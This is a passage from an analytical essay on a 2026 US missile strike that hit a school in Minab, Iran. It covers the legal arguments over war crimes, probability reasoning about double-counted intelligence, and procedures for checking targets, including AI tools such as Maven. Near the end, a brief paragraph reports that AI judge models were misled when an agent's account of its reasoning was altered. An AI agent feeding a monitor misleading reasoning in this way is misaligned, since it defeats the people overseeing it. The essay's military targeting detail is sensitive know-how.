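Most of the published legal argument is about whether a failure to verify a target amounts to a war crime. Just Security's analysis, written six months before the UN report, also concluded that attacking on such old data was hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. It added that if nobody reassessed the target between missile impacts, the attackers may also have breached their duty to take constant care to spare civilians. But it expressed doubt that prosecutors could prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. It described an American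 court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, since prosecutors would only have to show that someone neglected a known duty.

The disagreement depends partly on which law applies. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and the statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the mission had to look to customary law. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence is not. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the middle position that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. An article in Lawfare likewise argued that attackers who were reckless enough may be guilty of a war crime, and urged investigators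 to consider whether cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff had contributed.

Even lawyers who strongly criticise American conduct in the war have found the mission's reasoning thin. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls it unconvincing, although its writer has no doubt that all sides committed war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify targets and thinks the mission could have argued it more convincingly.

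Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) gives a definition of indiscriminate attacks that includes those "not directed at a known military objective". That fits bombs scattered over a town more easily than missiles aimed at a particular building that the attackers apparently took for a military one. The mission can answer that an unverified objective is not a known one, but on that reading many careless mistakes could count as indiscriminate attacks.

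The other issue is what the attackers were aware of. Suppose one record in 50 in a target database is out of date. A commander who knows this and approves 1,000 targets should expect about 20 wrongful strikes, yet the risk at any one building is only 2%. Whether he was "aware of a substantial risk" depends on whether the risk is assessed across the campaign or at the school. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored general warnings about old intelligence, which supports the charge of recklessness about the campaign. Nobody has shown publicly that a person who approved this target knew of the analyst's 2019 note about the site. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the UN mission also relied on statements and actions by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. These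 are evidence of the leaders' attitude, but weaker evidence of what the targeting staff knew.

The finding that the attackers failed in their duty to verify looks much stronger than the finding of a war crime. It rests on evidence about what staff could have checked, much of which is visible from space, while a war crime finding also requires evidence about what people were thinking, and most of that is in an unpublished Pentagon report. Trumbull (2026) argues more generally in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after a strike kills civilians.

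### Watchlists and reasonable suspicion

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and that is appropriate for a finding that calls for further investigation. US terrorism watchlists use a low standard for a similar reason. Under government guidance from 2013, which The Intercept published in 2014, an agency can nominate a person on "reasonable suspicion" of involvement in terrorism. This requires specific information and rational inferences from it, but not "concrete facts". The government accepted about 99% of the nominations made in 2013, according to figures it disclosed in a lawsuit.

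Courts don't define reasonable suspicion as a percentage, but when the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in 1982, their average estimate was about 30%, compared with about 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The threshold formula shows why a low standard can be right for a mild measure. If letting a terrorist board an aircraft is 99 times as bad as questioning an innocent traveller for an hour, officials should question anyone with more than a 1% chance of being a terrorist. This case for a low threshold at the airport is sound, although being on a watchlist can have far worse consequences than an hour's delay, and many people have challenged their listing in court.

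The same entry cannot support a strike. If 30% of the people on a list were really involved in terrorism, attacking them all would mean that seven in ten of the victims were not. To get from 30% to a threshold of 90%, staff would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21. They could not count the reports that put a man on the list again, because the 30% already includes them. The guidance's definition of involvement in terrorism is also much broader than the definition of a lawful target in an armed conflict.

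Software makes it easy to lose track of the standard of evidence behind a listing. In a database, a name added on suspicion and a name added after a conviction may both appear as "listed: yes". If developers train a model on the list as examples of known terrorists, a high score means only that someone resembles people whom officials once had reason to suspect. An analyst who wants to use a listing for a more serious purpose than the list was built for has to go back to the reports behind it and assess them against the higher standard.

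## Procedures for checking the evidence before a decision

A commander who has chosen a threshold of 90% still needs to know whether the figure on the screen is reliable enough to compare with it. Staff can check this with several procedures, and the example of a second fictional building shows what each one adds.

### One garage, five reports

An armed group may be assembling attack drones in a garage in a town it controls. About one in five of the garages its members visit is a workshop of this kind, so the prior probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Five items support the claim:

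- An informant told his handler that the group builds drones there.
- An allied service reported the same.
- The target database lists the garage as a drone workshop.
- In an intercepted phone call, a man said that "the wings are ready" at the garage.
- A language model that reads transcripts flagged the garage as a suspected workshop.

Staff judge each item to be three times as likely if the garage is a drone workshop as if it isn't. If they treat all five as independent, they get:

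3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 243 to 4, or 98%

The garage goes on the strike list. An officer then traces each item back. The ally got its claim from the informant, a clerk wrote the database entry from his tip, and the language model had read only the transcript of the call. There are two origins, and the copies add nothing:

3 × 3 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 69%

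The garage comes off the list, although nobody has learned anything new about the building. If staff then discover that the informant has never been near the garage, the call is the only evidence left, and the probability falls to 43%.

The 20% and the ratio of 3 are both rough estimates, so the officer tries others.

| Assumptions | Five independent items | Two origins | Without the first origin |
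|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 20%, ratio 3 | 98% | 69% | 43% |
| Prior 10%, ratio 3 | 96% | 50% | 25% |
| Prior 40%, ratio 3 | 99% | 86% | 67% |
| Prior 20%, ratio 2 | 89% | 50% | 33% |
| Prior 20%, ratio 5 | 99.9% | 86% | 56% |

The probability varies a lot between rows, but with two origins it never reaches 90%, so the decision hardly changes. Reaching 90% would take a ratio of 6 for each origin or a prior of 50%. Staff who can't say whether the ratio is 2 or 5 can still say that this file is not enough for a strike. Even if the ally turned out to have its own source, the probability would be only 87%.

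### Recording origins and removing them

The garage's five reports were easy to trace because the example stated what each one relied on. In practice, whoever files a report has to record this at the time, which takes a few minutes, whereas reconstructing it later can take days. Allies may refuse to identify a source, but two services could exchange coded identifiers that show whether they are using the same person without naming him.

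People in the experiments described earlier could usually correct for overlap once they noticed it, which is a reason to record the origins of the evidence. But showing the overlap may not be enough, because in the experiment with correlated cues that Karvetski and Mandel cite, people double counted even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. It would be safer for software to do the counting from the recorded origins than to display them in an extra column and rely on readers to correct for the overlap.

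Once the origins are recorded, a computer can take less than a second to recalculate the probability with each one removed. For the garage, removing either the informant or the call gives 43%. If the five items had been independent, removing one would have lowered the probability only from 98% to 95%, and the commander could still have acted. Staff can use the results to see whether a case could stand without one of its sources, and which source to question first.

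Nobody seems to have published a trial of this procedure in targeting. The case for it rests on arithmetic and on the finding that analysts with a full file are slow to revise a judgement when one source fails. The procedure works only if staff have correctly separated the origins of the evidence. If the informant was the man on the phone, there is only one origin, and removing it leaves the prior of 20%.

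### Expiry dates

A record with an expiry date lapses unless someone looks at the site again. The right interval depends on how quickly the use of such sites changes, which staff would have to estimate from past checks. Rechecking can take a lot of time and work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target records on North Korea in 2017. They needed new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical records alone took more than a year.

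A form of expiry warning already existed before the Minab strike. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that, according to CNN's sources, commanders ignored alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked.

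If that account is right, a warning alone is too easy to dismiss. A stricter system would keep an expired record off the strike list until a named officer either renewed it from a dated observation or signed to approve its use without renewal. The drawback is that many targets would be missing from the list on the first day of a war, although staff could renew the records for most fixed sites beforehand.

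Test results for software go out of date too. Richard and colleagues propose that these results should expire under defined conditions and that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They point out that a system that retains information from earlier missions can start to behave differently without a change in version number, so requiring new tests only after an update isn't enough.

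### A second look by a different sensor

The probability that the garage is a workshop is still 69%. Staff could send a drone with a radio receiver to check for the control signals used in drone testing. Suppose the receiver would detect such signals at 80% of real workshops and 10% of other garages, and that its errors are independent of those of the informant and the call. Detecting signals would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability to 95%. Detecting none would lower it to 33%.

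The flight is worth making, even though it takes some hours of aircraft time and risks alerting the group, because one of the two results would move the case across the threshold. A different type of sensor is useful because it has different weaknesses. A roof or cloud that blocks a camera's view does not block a radio signal in the same way. But the receiver's result can still be misleading if the signals have an innocent source. In this example, the receiver picks up the signals, and the garage goes back on the list at 95%.

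### Reviewing without the first verdict

Before the strike, a second analyst reviews the case. If she reads the file first, she will see the garage as a suspected drone workshop. In a blind review, she would first look at recent, unlabeled images of ten garages, including this one, and say what each is used for. She would then read the file.

The best evidence for blind review comes from fingerprint examination. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who was not involved. Two more FBI examiners, who knew that a colleague had already made the match, confirmed it, and so did a court-appointed expert. The Spanish police then identified the print as another man's.

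Two years later, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in ordinary casework, but said it was the mistaken Mayfield match. Only one of the five still called the pair a match. The sample is tiny, but the examiners were judging the same prints as before, so the false story is the most likely reason the other four changed their judgment.

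Bradford Ulery and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2011, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of the relevant comparisons and missed 7.5% of true matches. Other examiners judged the same pairs without seeing the first verdict, and their judgments would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones.

A pair of fingerprints usually contains the information needed to judge whether they match, but images taken from above may not show how a garage is used. Blind reviewers also lack context that they could properly use, such as a curfew that explains night deliveries, so they should see the file after writing down a first answer. Hiding the earlier verdict also does not solve the problem of outdated images, such as pictures that are seven years old.

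### A right to abstain

The fingerprint examiners could answer "inconclusive", which probably helped keep false matches so rare. A targeting reviewer needs the same option. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 buildings. The images of 60 are clear, and she is right about 95% of those. For the other 40 she can only guess, and she is right half the time. If she has to answer every time, 77 of her 100 answers are right, but nobody else can tell which ones were guesses. If she can answer "inconclusive" for the 40 unclear buildings, 57 of her remaining 60 answers are right, and the commander knows which buildings need a better look.

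The analyst who reviews the garage abstains, writing that she can't tell what goes on inside. If the screen had offered only "approve" and "object", she would probably have approved, because she saw nothing wrong. Software must never count an abstention as an approval or leave it out of the tally, since either would make three approvals and one abstention look unanimous.

Abstaining creates more work for someone else, and reviewers could use it to avoid hard cases. Supervisors can check for this by comparing how often different reviewers abstain on similar files. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a system's recommendation, and this record should also include abstentions.

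### Searching for disqualifying facts

So far everyone has asked whether the evidence suggests the garage is a drone workshop. Another officer now gets ten minutes to find anything that would rule it out as a target. She searches a local business directory and finds a firm at that address that builds crop-spraying drones for farmers.

If the garage belongs to a farm drone supplier, that would explain both the phone call and the radio signals. A man at such a firm might well say that the wings are ready, and its mechanics test drones every day. Neither item therefore helps to distinguish an armed group's workshop from a farm supplier's. Suppose, pessimistically, that one such firm in five secretly works for the group. Only the informant's tip can then raise the probability above 20%, and it raises it to 43%. If he just saw farm drones through the door, his tip is weak evidence too. The commander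 takes the garage off the list, and staff keep watching it.

The receiver's ratio of 8 came from comparing workshops with ordinary garages, and further listening could not have exposed that mistake. A search like this takes minutes, can overturn a case at 95%, and would have identified the school in Minab. Failing to find a listing is much weaker evidence, because many small firms have none. An armed group could also create a false listing.

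### Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal method with a similar aim, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already favour. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side, mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend the method.

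Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

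| Analysts who | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that fitted their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough but no more accurate, partly because it neglected the population shares. The 12 facts alone favoured the Conda and a tribe called the Acanda about equally. The Conda were six times as numerous as the Acanda, which made them clearly the more likely answer, but ACH has no step for including a base rate.

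The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 based their conclusion on the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires, while most weighed the evidence for and against. The participants averaged only 14 months' experience in the job, so more practice might have produced better results, although it wouldn't have added the missing step.

Other experiments provide little support for ACH either. Karvetski and Mandel had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether suspects in graffiti cases belonged to gangs. The evidence was vaguer than in the tribal task and closer to real intelligence, with terms such as "likely" and sources graded by the Admiralty Code. People who used ACH did no better than the others on any measure of consistency. They also cite an experiment in which a group's averaged estimates were more accurate before its members used ACH than afterwards. A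 2008 study found that ACH reduced bias in people without analytic experience, but it had only 24 participants.

A structured method helps reviewers by making analysts show their steps, but the answer can be only as good as those steps. In an ACH table for the garage, an analyst could fill in every cell correctly and still double count, because all five of the original reports, including the three copies, would count against "ordinary garage".

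ACH might also have helped by prompting someone to add a column for "civilian drone firm". The tribal experiment couldn't measure this benefit because it gave the analysts all four hypotheses. Training people to count cases, as with the warehouses earlier, looks more promising for the calculation itself. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which intelligence analysts estimated how likely two alternatives were and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated more likely, but 83% did after brief training with counting diagrams.

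### Target vetting and civilian-harm teams

In American doctrine, target vetting is an optional step after a command has assembled its target list. Reviewers look at any new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is, according to former senior intelligence officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's account also draws on a non-public version of the doctrine, revised in April 2026.

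Central Command vetted targets in the run-up to the war with Iran, according to the same account. It isn't publicly known whether that vetting covered the school or what the reviewers looked at. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers would also have scrutinized such a site while it was on the command's long-standing list, and that people would have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. These reviews would have provided several chances to catch the error.

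The doctrine treats the Modernized Integrated Database as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. If the database wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, the same mistake can keep the school off the no-strike list, and an officer who compares the two lists will find no conflict. More vetting alone wouldn't fix this. Vetting is most useful when reviewers have to use at least one source from outside the database.

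Civilian-harm teams can provide such a source. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) dates the Pentagon's programme to 2022. About 200 people once worked on it across the military, according to *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News). After the 2025 cuts, Central Command refilled a handful of the positions it had lost.

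Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They know the work well, but some may have an interest in defending it, and nobody has published a comparison of similar strikes with and without such a review. The better argument for the programme is that the teams can use maps, listings and images that the target analysts never consulted.

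### What changed after Minab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command had revised its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) and 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* both summarize that report, the latter by way of the Russian agency RIA Novosti. The two summaries agree closely, as expected given their shared source.

By this account, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven have altered the software in dozens of ways. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more publicly available information on civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, so an error it catches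 may remain there for the next user. Some defence officials and outside experts think a similar mistake could happen again.

A person familiar with the new capabilities told Bloomberg, in an earlier investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the software looks for facts that would disqualify a target and has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can judge how good the software is without knowing how many errors it missed and how many correct targets it wrongly flagged.

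### Can the same platform check itself?

The changes combine two different checks. If Maven compares a target with a public map or business listing, the new data can reveal errors that the original file couldn't. If it only rereads the file, it can find contradictions between reports but not a wrong label that they all repeat.

The first system's verdict can also bias the software that reviews it. Richard and colleagues cite research on AI models that judge the work of other AI agents. When researchers changed an agent's account of its reasoning but not its actions, the judging models' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. A re-review should therefore start from the images and reports, without the first system's label or explanation.

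Central Command could measure how independent the re-review is of the ordinary process. It would take 200 sites whose use it has confirmed on the ground, plant a wrong label in the records of 100, and put all 200 through the ordinary process and then the re-review. Suppose the ordinary process catches 60 of the 100 errors and the re-review catches 70. The benefit of the re-review depends on how many of the 40 missed errors it catches. If its mistakes are independent, it should catch about 70% of them, or 28, and leave 12. If it catches 58 of the 60 errors already found and only 12 of the 40 missed, 28 wrong labels get through.

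The 100 correct records would show how often the re-review raises a false alarm. Repeating the test without the public data would show whether the improvement comes from the software's reasoning or from that data. If it comes from the data, analysts without Maven could use the data too.

### Speed and volume

Commanders have a serious objection to all this checking, because slow forces lose. Delay can also kill people if a missile launcher survives while someone waits for a second sensor. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and Defense One (2026) describes the benefit as moving faster than the enemy can react. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes the same case in Al-Monitor (2026), which also cites an estimate that US forces settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks.

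CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* goes further and states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from features such as a shared live display and a function for people to validate AI labels. Those features could help, but only a comparison of error rates would show that faster decisions are no less accurate. Defense One interprets the Minab strike as a sign that targets are now generated faster than people can validate them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

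Staff can reduce the time spent on checks by matching the length of each check to the harm a mistake would do. A two-hour check of each of 500 targets a day would take 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. If 400 of those targets are vehicles, launchers and isolated radars that get ten minutes each, and 100 are buildings in inhabited areas that get four hours each, the total falls to about 467 hours, or 58 people. Strikes on fixed buildings can also usually wait, and staff can check many of these buildings before a war starts.

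Grading could also apply after a mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly when a strike causes grave civilian harm. It notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If one in 1,000 relied on a record as wrong as the one for Minab, that would be 13 or 14 strikes. Commanders could limit the pause to fixed sites whose records come from the same database as the faulty one and are equally old. They could still strike a launcher that a drone is watching.

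The database record being checked must not determine how thorough the check is. A system that relied on the database label "naval facility" would have given the school in Minab only the ten-minute check. Staff could instead use a current image and a public map to choose the level of checking. They could give the longer check to any building near homes or a school, and to any building whose surroundings nobody has looked at.
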